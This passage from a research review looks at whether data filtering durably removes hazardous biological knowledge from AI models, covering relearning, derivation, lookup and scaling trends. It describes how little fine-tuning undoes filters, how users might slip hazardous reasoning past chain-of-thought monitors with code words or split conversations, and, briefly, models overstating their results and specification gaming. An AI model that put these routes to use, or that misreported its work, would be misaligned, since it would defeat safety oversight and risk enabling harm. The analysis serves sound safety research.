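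They also found signs that Evo 2 contained relevant information before any such retraining. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, using a small set of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viruses. The formula predicted other such measurements about as well as a different model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

This looks more like reconstruction, since harmless DNA may have taught Evo 2 something that also applies to viruses. But the formula was fitted to viral measurements, and when the researchers applied the same procedure to a language model that had never trained on DNA sequences, that model scored about two-thirds as well as Evo 2. Much of the apparent knowledge may therefore have come from the measurements. The predictions were only modestly accurate, and the researchers do not regard them as a real-world threat.

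Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody can tell how much its filter achieved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* avoids this problem by training protein models of the same size with and without viral proteins. Training on the removed sequences reversed the filter's effect for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model, but this again is relearning from the removed data.

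A second experiment in the same work is a better test of reconstruction because the extra training used only permitted data. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship between the predicted and actual rankings.

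| Model | Score on viral proteins before | Score after training on non-viral measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Unfiltered | about 0.257 | 0.305 |

Fine-tuning without any viral data closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap to the unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. These figures overstate how well harmless data replaces the removed data, because the unfiltered model improved too. When both models were fine-tuned in the same way, the gap between them shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth. Most of the filtered model's gain probably came from practice at predicting the effects of mutations, which helps with any protein. The remaining gap persisted throughout the training.

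In the two largest models, the filter also hurt predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, meaning how well it performs its function for the virus. This fits the distinction between derivable and contingent knowledge. The same chemistry determines whether any protein is stable, so a model can learn about stability from harmless proteins, while fitness depends more on the particular virus.

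When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model became worse at predicting those families' sequences and stayed about the same on most others. They conclude that the models needed data from a family to become good at predicting its sequences. However, the unfiltered models were also poor at some families, and filtering tended to have less effect on those. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that the model would have known little about a family even without filtering, rather than that it rebuilt the missing knowledge.

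These results don't transfer directly to language models, because a sequence model learns statistical patterns in strings of letters and cannot learn from a textbook that explains why the patterns exist. They do suggest that general principles carry over from permitted data more readily than details do.

### False documents that raised test scores

Filtered models scored higher after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on false biology. Of the results in language models, this one looks most like reconstruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote two false versions of the proxy papers. In one, it changed the advanced details so that a non-expert would not notice. In the other, it replaced them with references to school-level cell biology, which left the text partly nonsensical.

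O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents containing false biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions rather than reconstruct true biology.

Their other results partly support this. The model with the strongest filter scored 49% on the 405 questions they had set aside as guessable and 35% on the rest. But practice with the format alone helped little. After training on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice questions, a filtered and an unfiltered model each gained only about two percentage points on the harder version of WMDP-Bio. If shortcuts explain the effect of the false documents, those shortcuts must depend on biological vocabulary.

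The models could also have learned from true information left in the false papers. Claude wrote these papers from the true ones, and was told to keep common knowledge in the subtler version and the main subject of each paragraph in the stranger one. The papers could therefore have contained real information about which topics belong together, or true statements that Claude failed to change. With two ordinary explanations available, the higher scores are not good evidence that the models reconstructed what was removed.

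### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on historical text is a safe way to test whether it can derive something it has never read. If the text ends in a certain year, it should contain none of the later discoveries, which researchers already know.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. They report no results for these tests.

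In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested what it knew about later events, but not whether it could derive later science. A third project, described in the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, aims more directly at discovery. Its developer trained a model further on physics texts from before 1900, as a step towards reinforcement learning for discovery. This required a new base model, because the standard one's training data included some text from after 1900.

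Such leaks are the main difficulty. Levine and colleagues found that their model knew of the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they had filtered the corpus for anachronisms. A modern introduction or footnote in an old book can be enough to cause a leak. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to library records that date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began before 1913 could bring in a volume that mentions the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a historical model appeared to rediscover relativity, its developers would first have to show that no such volume in its training data had explained it.

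Fine-tuning can also bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to grade their model's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge made its behaviour less true to the period. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They built their fine-tuning answers from passages written before 1913, using only words from the passage and a short list of common function words.

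Their tests found few leaks, partly because the model recalled little of anything. One fine-tuned version correctly described and dated 0.1% of events after the cutoff and 6.2% of events before it. The base model answered 43% of easy school science questions correctly, while guessing would score about 25% and a smaller modern model scored 77%.

A model this weak would probably fail to discover relativity whatever its training data contained, so its failure would reveal little. A date cutoff also removes a century of supporting science that a hazard filter would leave in, so failure would be poor evidence about such filters. Success would be much more informative if the developers could rule out leaks of later text into the training data.

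A programming test has come closest to a positive result so far. Levine and colleagues took models trained on pre-1931 text, showed them a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Larger training runs slowly improved the results, but the models remained far behind ones trained on web text. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was shown a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

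That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, even though programming did not exist when the model's training texts were written. But the prompt included examples in the programming language, so the model was extending those examples rather than reconstructing programming from old books.

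## Whether a model can work out or look up what it was never taught

Users can paste documents into the prompt, and many models can also search the web, run code and reason at length before they answer. A model might therefore *look up* knowledge that was filtered from its training data, by reading text that states it, or *derive* it, by reasoning from what it already knows. Lookup takes little skill, but if nobody has written the answer down, the model has to derive it, which takes far more.

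### Questions with and without the source

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest kind of lookup. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the proxy subject. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone could answer easily with the abstract. They gave each model the questions "closed-book", with no other text, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

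The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models, but they could still understand biology text they were given. These models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so a more capable filtered model would presumably do at least as well.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, made up for this weakness. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even with the abstract in the prompt, but fine-tuning removed this protection.

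An attacker who has the hazardous papers would find it much easier to paste one into a prompt than to fine-tune a model on thousands of them. But an abstract helps only with the questions it covers, so the attacker has to know which paper to paste.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same weakness by storing dual-use knowledge in a database outside the model and giving only trusted users access. A vetted virologist would then have an assistant that could draw on this knowledge, while other users would have only the filtered model.

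### Searching an unfamiliar subject

The open-book test didn't measure whether models could search for information, because every model received the right abstract and no wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model. Their argument is most convincing for a single fact that the person knows they need, and less convincing for an agent that can run hundreds of searches, read the results and combine them.

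It is unclear whether a model that was never taught a subject searches for information about it less well than an expert model would. Unfamiliar vocabulary is probably a small obstacle. A cook who has never heard of hollandaise can search for a warm sauce of egg yolk and butter and learn its name from the first result, and a filtered model could do something similar.

Judging the results is harder. If ten recipes disagree about how hot the yolks should get, a cook who understands why sauces split can rule some of them out, but a beginner has to guess. A model may also fail to search for a step because it has no knowledge of it, and specialists often leave out of their papers what they expect colleagues to know. The laboratory agents that Reilly and colleagues tested had a related problem, since they often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it.

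The handicap should depend on how much the filter removed. A model trained without one niche topic has still learned the surrounding science and can probably make sense of a paper on that topic. The medical filters of Rathi and Radford removed much more. One filtered model's answer to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another model's answer listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Models that make such errors would have trouble telling a good medical page from a bad one. But these models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford suspect that a sufficiently capable model could learn a filtered-out subject from a few examples returned by a search tool.

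### Proofs that no training text contained

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that a model can derive something it has never read. If nobody has proved a theorem, the training corpus cannot contain a proof of it. This rules out the leaks that make results from models trained on old text hard to interpret.

AI systems settled several long-open problems in 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

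Rebuilding a known technique should be easier than solving these problems in one respect, because the person asking the model already knows that the technique works and can describe what it does. The mathematicians and models working on these problems could not be sure what the answer would be or whether anyone could find it.

In other respects, mathematics is an unusually favourable case for working out what was never taught. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model can derive it by reasoning alone. A laboratory procedure may also depend on measurements that a model cannot deduce if the text left after filtering contains no information about them.

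### Why quick checking helps

Mathematics also has the advantage that a model can often check its answers quickly. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, went through a more formal check. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had done the work and that a computer had checked the main theorems.

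Even a low success rate can be useful if answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a single attempt by a model at a problem has a 0.1% chance of being correct, so a user who receives one unchecked attempt will rarely get a correct answer. If the model makes 5,000 independent attempts and a computer checks them all, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is over 99%.

The time each check takes also matters. On average, the model in this example needs 1,000 attempts to succeed. That takes about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, but about 19 years if each takes a week of laboratory work and the user can run only one at a time. A well-equipped laboratory can run many tests at once, but each one still uses materials and skilled labour, and a failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong.

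*An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives an example from software. In about two days, an AI agent tried around 700 changes to researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training a small language model. About 20 of them were useful, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these improvements by hand. The agent's low success rate hardly mattered because it could test each change within minutes.

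Quick checking helps only if the model proposes something worth checking. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the Jacobian counterexample. The check must also measure the right thing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. According to its title, the winning model also excels at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a test while missing its purpose. A model that designs a laboratory procedure against a rough computer simulation could likewise produce one that does well in the simulation but fails in the lab, and the user would find out only by trying it.

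### Protein designs that needed a laboratory

Protein design lies between mathematics and laboratory work, because a computer can estimate whether a design will work but only an experiment can confirm it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how general-purpose language models design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. Researchers normally use specialised biology models for this.

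In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 was given the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, it suggested how the small protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and chemical building blocks would support that fit. Specialised models then supplied the exact sequences and chose the most promising designs, and a partner company made and tested 322 of them.

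Of these, 35 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets. Each target had at least one successful design, but 18 of the 35 were for the same target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% success rate that RFdiffusion's developers reported for their specialised model on five targets in 2023. OpenAI points out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly developers screen the designs beforehand and on what they count as attachment.

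The models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to it. Repairing or adapting a known procedure may similarly be easier for a model than creating one, so a filter that leaves part of a procedure in the corpus may protect less than one that removes all of it.

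These results are evidence that the models derived the designs rather than recalling them, because the new proteins were not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the models' written reasoning draws on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, but warns that memorised material may have raised some of the scores on its computer benchmarks. Attachment is also only an early step, and is weak evidence that a protein is stable or does anything useful.

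The experiment also shows how important laboratory tests are. Nearly nine in ten of the 322 designs failed even though they had passed the screening. A laboratory that can test a few hundred candidates can tolerate that failure rate, but someone without a laboratory would have no way to tell which 35 designs worked.

### Attempts to invent a training method

The strongest evidence against models being able to work out what they were never taught comes from AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

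The models' write-ups also overstated their results. A novice who tries to misuse a model by asking it to derive a procedure can't independently judge the answer, and may waste months on a method that doesn't work.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Some of their advantage may come from being more capable in general, so the comparison does not show exactly how much knowing the method helped. The results suggest that a model can know about a method and still struggle to make it work.

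The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar test, in which agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. In earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on others' published attempts. The company therefore cut off the agents' internet access for this test, which also meant they couldn't look up answers.

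Some agents made good progress, and Fable 5 and Opus 5, another Anthropic model, were far ahead of the rest. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the changes that worked resembled ones already in the literature. If models succeed mainly by adapting ideas they have read about, a filter that removes those ideas should make the missing knowledge considerably harder to derive.

Fable 5 did well in this test and badly in Epoch AI's, and a Fable model also helped find the Jacobian counterexample. Success in one field is therefore a poor guide to success in another. Quick checking can't fully explain these results, because a computer can also check a new training method, although each check takes more computation than checking a line of algebra. Prime Intellect's task may have been easier because small, familiar changes could add up to a large improvement, whereas the models in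 Epoch AI's test had to match one particular invention.

### Models that already knew the field

No developer had filtered the relevant subject out of any of these models' training data. The models that solved mathematical problems could draw on the mathematical literature, and OpenAI's models knew a great deal about proteins. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four measures of biological knowledge.

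All the evidence that models can work out difficult results they were never taught comes from models trained on much of the relevant field's literature. A filtered model would have less to reason from and would be worse at recognising a promising idea or an implausible result. It might have to rebuild several basic facts before it could start working out the one the user wanted. A broadly filtered model would probably do less well in biology than the mathematical successes of these more widely trained models suggest.

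Epoch AI's test most closely resembles a narrow filter, since the two models lacked one invention but knew the field around it. Their poor results are encouraging for efforts to remove a single dangerous technique, but the missing method was new, and little else in the literature would have referred to it. An older technique leaves traces in textbooks, later research and the names of tools used for it, which a model could use as hints.

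### Reasoning in view of a monitor

Derivation may also be easier to detect than recall because, as Rathi and Radford argue, the model has to reason at length where a classifier can read it. Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of detecting a problem on any one page. If the model had to write 50 pages of reasoning, and the chances were independent, the classifier would catch the attempt about 92% of the time, compared with 5% for a one-page answer. In practice, the chances are not independent. For example, if a user persuades the model to write about the whole problem in code words, a classifier that misses the first page will probably miss the rest.

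When a model works out hazardous knowledge from harmless science, most of its reasoning will look like harmless science, so its purpose can be hard to recognize. Similarly, a model working out how to make hollandaise might write pages about emulsions and the temperature at which eggs set, as would a model helping with a custard. The purpose may become obvious only near the end, or not at all if the user splits the work across several conversations and combines the results themselves.

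The commenter on Roland and colleagues' post who pointed to the extra computing power also concluded that making a model derive virology from material in the prompt is never worse than letting it learn virology in training. This is right about misuse, but it overlooks honest users, who would also have to wait and pay for the model to derive what it could otherwise have remembered.

The argument from visible reasoning has become weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining. If a model derives a hazardous answer without visible reasoning, a classifier has no more text to check than if the model had remembered the answer.

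Even if a model reasons silently, a monitor can still read its final answer and see when it searches for papers, runs simulations or asks the user for laboratory results. Silent reasoning is therefore the greatest problem for derivations that need no outside information. Procedures that depend on outside measurements should stay more visible, because the model has to obtain those measurements.

### Open-weight models

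None of this applies to an open-weight model running on a private machine, because nobody monitors it and, as Casper and colleagues note, users can easily turn off any classifiers that come with it. Users can also give the model any search tool or private collection of papers, so the developer can't control what the model looks up either.

AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If biology follows a similar pattern, an ability to derive hazardous knowledge could appear in unmonitored models within a year of first appearing in a monitored one.

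For these models, filtering can only work by making derivation slow, expensive or unreliable. Epoch AI's models cost thousands of dollars to run and still fell far short of the human method. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, which would also be more likely to have a laboratory where it could check the model's answers.

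## Whether filtering gains or loses ground as models grow

In most published comparisons, filtered models have fallen further behind unfiltered ones as both have grown, though the filtered models have also kept improving at the subject the filter removed. One might expect the gap to shrink instead, because a larger model learns more from each document and reasons better.

### Reading the slowdown from a loss curve

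Rathi and Radford's medical models showed the steepest trend. The compute slowdown rose steadily with model size, reaching about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters.

To calculate it, they trained a series of unfiltered models, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and measured each one's loss on medical articles. They plotted loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and joined the points. For each filtered model, they then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

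slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

When the training text grows in step with the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with roughly 330 million. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the matching unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained, which makes it less certain than the 30.

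### Falling behind while still improving

The slowdown is a relative measure, because it compares a filtered model with unfiltered ones. To see how much the filtered model has learned in absolute terms, divide its training compute *C* by its slowdown *s*. This gives its *effective compute* on the forget domain, meaning the compute that would have taken an unfiltered model equally far. If the slowdown grows as a power of compute, then

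*s* ∝ *C*^β, so *C* / *s* ∝ *C*^(1 − β)

If β is 0.5, using a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, but it also raises the model's effective compute on the forget domain tenfold. The larger model therefore learns more about the hazard than the smaller one did, even though the filter looks ten times more effective. Filtered models would stop improving with size only if β reached 1, and would get worse only if β exceeded 1.

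β also follows from the slopes of the two loss curves. If unfiltered loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) and filtered loss falls as *C*^(−*b*), then setting the two losses equal gives β = 1 − *b*/*a*. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered curves are flatter on medicine, which means that *b* is smaller than *a*. As long as filtered loss falls at all, β is below 1.

Their published results allow a rough estimate of β. Compute grew about 890-fold from their smallest model to their largest. If the smallest model's slowdown from document filtering was 1 (no effect), a rise to 30 in the largest would require a β of 0.5. If the smallest model already had a slowdown of 5, β would be only about 0.26. So β for document filtering is at most 0.5. Token removal must have a higher β unless it already had a very large effect on the smallest model.

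Rathi and Radford also tested whether a simple classifier could tell medical words from others by reading a model's internal activity. The classifier worked less well on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Larger filtered models therefore came closer to unfiltered ones in recognising medical language, though that requires much less than knowing medicine.

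On a practical task, the gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models also widens as the models grow, though the filtered models still improve. On the viral mutation test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered model therefore gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered one (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it gained 99% as much.

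### Modules that a developer can delete

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared filtering with GRAM, their form of knowledge localisation, over a wider range of sizes. GRAM stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of an ordinary language model has a large block of hidden units, which GRAM keeps as the *core*. It adds a small module beside the core for each subject that the developer may want to remove. The layer adds up their outputs:

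output = core + *m*₁ × module₁ + *m*₂ × module₂ + …

Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The main experiments had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

During training, the kind of text determines which parts of the model learn from it:

- On general text, the core always learns. About a fifth of the time, one randomly chosen module also joins in, so that the core works well whether the modules are on or off.
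- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only about half the time.

The developer can keep or delete each of the four modules after training, so one training run yields 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from the specialised text, from never to always. Learning from it more often improved general performance, but the model also kept more of what they wanted to remove.

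The stories also illustrate what deleting a module does. One began with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for alien stories switched on, the model described a small alien in the yard. Without it, the model wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.5 means a model does as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did halfway through training. The inverse, here 2, can be read as a slowdown factor. In models with 800 million parameters, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.53 for filtering and 0.54 for GRAM. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the missing text raised these to 0.58 and 0.63. An unlearning method started lower, at 0.46, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.91.

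The results behind these averages differ widely by subject. When GRAM kept only its virology module, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp (a slowdown of about 14 times), 0.65 for nuclear physics (about 1.5 times) and 0.76 for cybersecurity (about 1.3 times). One likely reason is that Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source. They removed specialist papers on computer security, but educational web pages about it would have stayed in the general data. Lisp looks unlike other code, and they had removed it from the general code collection.

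### Seven sizes of model

For the scaling test, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes and increased the training text along with the model. Text on the four specialised subjects always amounted to 1% of the general text. Roland and colleagues give these results for ordinary filtering:

| Parameters | General training text (tokens) | Compute ratio on removed subjects | Ratio after fine-tuning |
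|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.0 billion | 0.665 | 1.051 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.581 | 0.945 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.540 | 0.787 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.500 | 0.661 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.491 | 0.579 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.427 | 0.474 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.419 | 0.449 |

GRAM's ratios before fine-tuning were slightly higher in the smallest models and almost identical in the largest. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues write that larger models fell further behind on virology. In the paper's scaling runs, however, virology was the subject the models kept, and the ratios in the table are averages for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

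The slowdown rose from about 1.5 to 2.4 while compute grew about 10,000-fold, which gives a β of only about 0.05. Even so, the filtered models' effective compute on the removed subjects grew roughly 6,500-fold. According to the blog post, the bigger models are still better at these subjects.

Much of the difference from Rathi and Radford's results probably comes from how the two groups measured the slowdown. Roland and colleagues compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size partway through training. At that point the unfiltered model has been trained on too little text for its size, and a smaller model could reach the same loss with less compute. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with those smaller, more efficient models, so the same shortfall counts as a larger slowdown. Rathi and Radford's corpus was also rich in medicine, whereas each specialised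 subject made up only about 0.25% of the text in the other study. An unfiltered model trained on less text about a subject has a smaller advantage over a filtered one.

The value of β makes an enormous difference to forecasts. Suppose that an unfiltered model gains some dangerous ability at 1,000 times the compute of the largest model tested. If the trends continued, a filtered model would gain it later:

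| Slowdown at the largest size tested | β | Compute the filtered model would need, relative to the unfiltered one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 900,000 times as much |
| 30 | 0.25 | 930 times as much |
| 2.4 | 0.05 | 3.6 times as much |

The filter would in effect be permanent in the first case and would give a developer a short delay in the last. Neither study removed hazardous biology, so the table cannot show which case is closer to the truth for that subject.

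### When half the labels are missing

The runs described so far used complete labels. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after hiding the labels of half the training data. The filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so about half of the specialised text stayed in the training data. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and let the whole model learn from it.

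The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption explains the difference. GRAM's general performance was a little lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

Fine-tuning then raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76 and left the filter's at 0.85, so GRAM lost well over half its advantage over the filter. The missing labels were also spread at random, unlike a real classifier's mistakes. If a module had no labelled examples of some kind of text, it might not absorb that kind of text.

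The test also bears on ordinary filtering. In the scaling runs, a model of this size filtered with complete labels had a ratio of about 0.5, although that model had kept virology. Leaving in half of the specialised text therefore undid most of the filter's effect. However, a filter that misses half of its target is very poor, and Roland and colleagues ran the test at only one model size. Repeating it at all seven sizes would show whether missed text matters more as models grow, which is the main worry of Shilov and colleagues. Their finding that leakage falls with size covers only their localisation method, in models of up to 64 million parameters.

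### How easily larger models relearn

In the scaling runs, fine-tuning restored less of the missing ability in larger models. The smallest filtered model recovered all of it, while the largest improved only from 0.419 to 0.449. Every model was fine-tuned on the same amount of text, about 0.5 million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest unfiltered model's training data, but about 0.2% for the largest. The trend therefore applies to a fixed collection of papers and does not show what an attacker with a larger collection could do.

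*DETER* measures how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The last column adds suppression, in which the method also trains the model not to predict medical text.

| Parameters | Document filtering (tokens) | Token filtering (tokens) | Document filtering with suppression (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
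| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

Document filtering became no harder to undo as models grew. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens to undo it, which would fill only about 17 papers of the length that O'Brien and colleagues used. Suppression became much harder to undo, even though the researchers applied it more gently at the largest size. They also removed more text with token filtering at that size, which may explain part of the last rise in the token filtering column.

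The numbers for plain filtering are probably so low because the unfiltered models had trained on educational web pages. A few papers can teach a filtered model how medical papers are written, which lowers its loss even if it learns little medicine. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including general scientific papers in the same format in the text every model trained on. Recovering exact facts also seems to take much more text, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far longer fine-tuning when tested on biology questions.

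Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their original training, to regain the filtered knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Among the protein models, larger ones needed proportionally more fine-tuning. The results may differ because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger language models trained on more text than the smaller ones.

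### What loss on text leaves out

The main scaling curves for language models measure how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to what a person could do with its help. Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions only to their largest models, because smaller ones did too poorly even without filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two of the exams, but results from one model size can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

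*DETER* comes closer to showing a trend on question answering. It compared each filtered model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions with an unfiltered model's. For document filtering, the difference was 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, with no steady change in between. For token filtering, it grew from 2.39 to 3.04. On this test, document filtering did not clearly become more effective as models grew. But a constant difference in loss can still mean a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss tends to take more compute than the last.

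An average over all the words in a text can also hide a serious lack of knowledge. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few technical sentences and found that removing a subject greatly increased the loss on specialised terms, such as "fission", but hardly changed it on common words. A model could therefore have a slowdown of only 2 on nuclear physics papers as a whole and still be unable to supply the few specialised terms that matter.

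The protein study tested practical predictions at several model sizes, and the gap did widen as models grew. Filtering made no statistically significant difference to mutation predictions in the smaller models, but it lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, the only one for which the researchers could be confident of a decline in the largest model. The average gap can therefore widen even if filtering barely affects many individual hazards.

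### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford's "U-shaped" conjecture is that filtering would become less effective again once models could learn hazardous knowledge from a few missed documents or search results. Shilov and colleagues share the worry about missed documents, while Wei and other sceptics also expect models to infer what was filtered out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

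If the trend reversed, β would turn negative, meaning that extra compute would help the filtered model more than the unfiltered one. Text that the filter missed could cause this, because a model tends to learn the most from the first few documents on a subject. More efficient learning would therefore add little to an unfiltered model trained on thousands of such documents, but could add a great deal to a filtered model trained on only a handful.

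Rathi and Radford's results are some evidence against an early reversal of this kind. Even their best classifier made mistakes, so their models presumably trained on some medical text that the filter missed. The slowdown still kept growing with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The later GRAM results are harder to interpret. The compute ratio barely fell between 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, but this may not mean the trend is turning, because the ratio had also barely fallen between 400 million and 800 million before dropping again. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they changed part of the training procedure at 5 billion.

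Inference from harmless text is even harder to rule out with small models. A model that can barely answer medical questions after training on medical text will not infer medicine from biology. If that ability appears only in far more capable models, it could not be predicted from the curves for smaller ones. Roland and colleagues trained their largest models on about 100 billion tokens, roughly 1/150 of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

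The gap could also narrow, even without leaks or inference, because the real hazardous literature is limited. Once an unfiltered model has learned most of it, the model has little left to gain, while a filtered model can go on improving through general science. Roland and colleagues instead kept specialised text at 1% of the general text, so their larger unfiltered models read far more of it, about 1 billion tokens compared with 10 million. The protein study offers some reassurance, because its models read the same amount of data at every size and the gap still widened up to 3 billion parameters. But its largest models may not have learned all they could from the viral sequences.

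Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality text when compute keeps growing but the supply of data does not. The results suggest that filters that look good in small experiments may eventually do worse than no filter, because they discard text that a large training run could have used. A hazard filter has a different purpose, and a developer may accept some loss of general ability. But a developer who runs short of data may also train on the same corpus several times, which would repeat every hazardous document that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford's curves and the GRAM curves do not cover that case, because they come from models trained on amounts of text matched to their size.

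## How broad a filter must be, and what developers report

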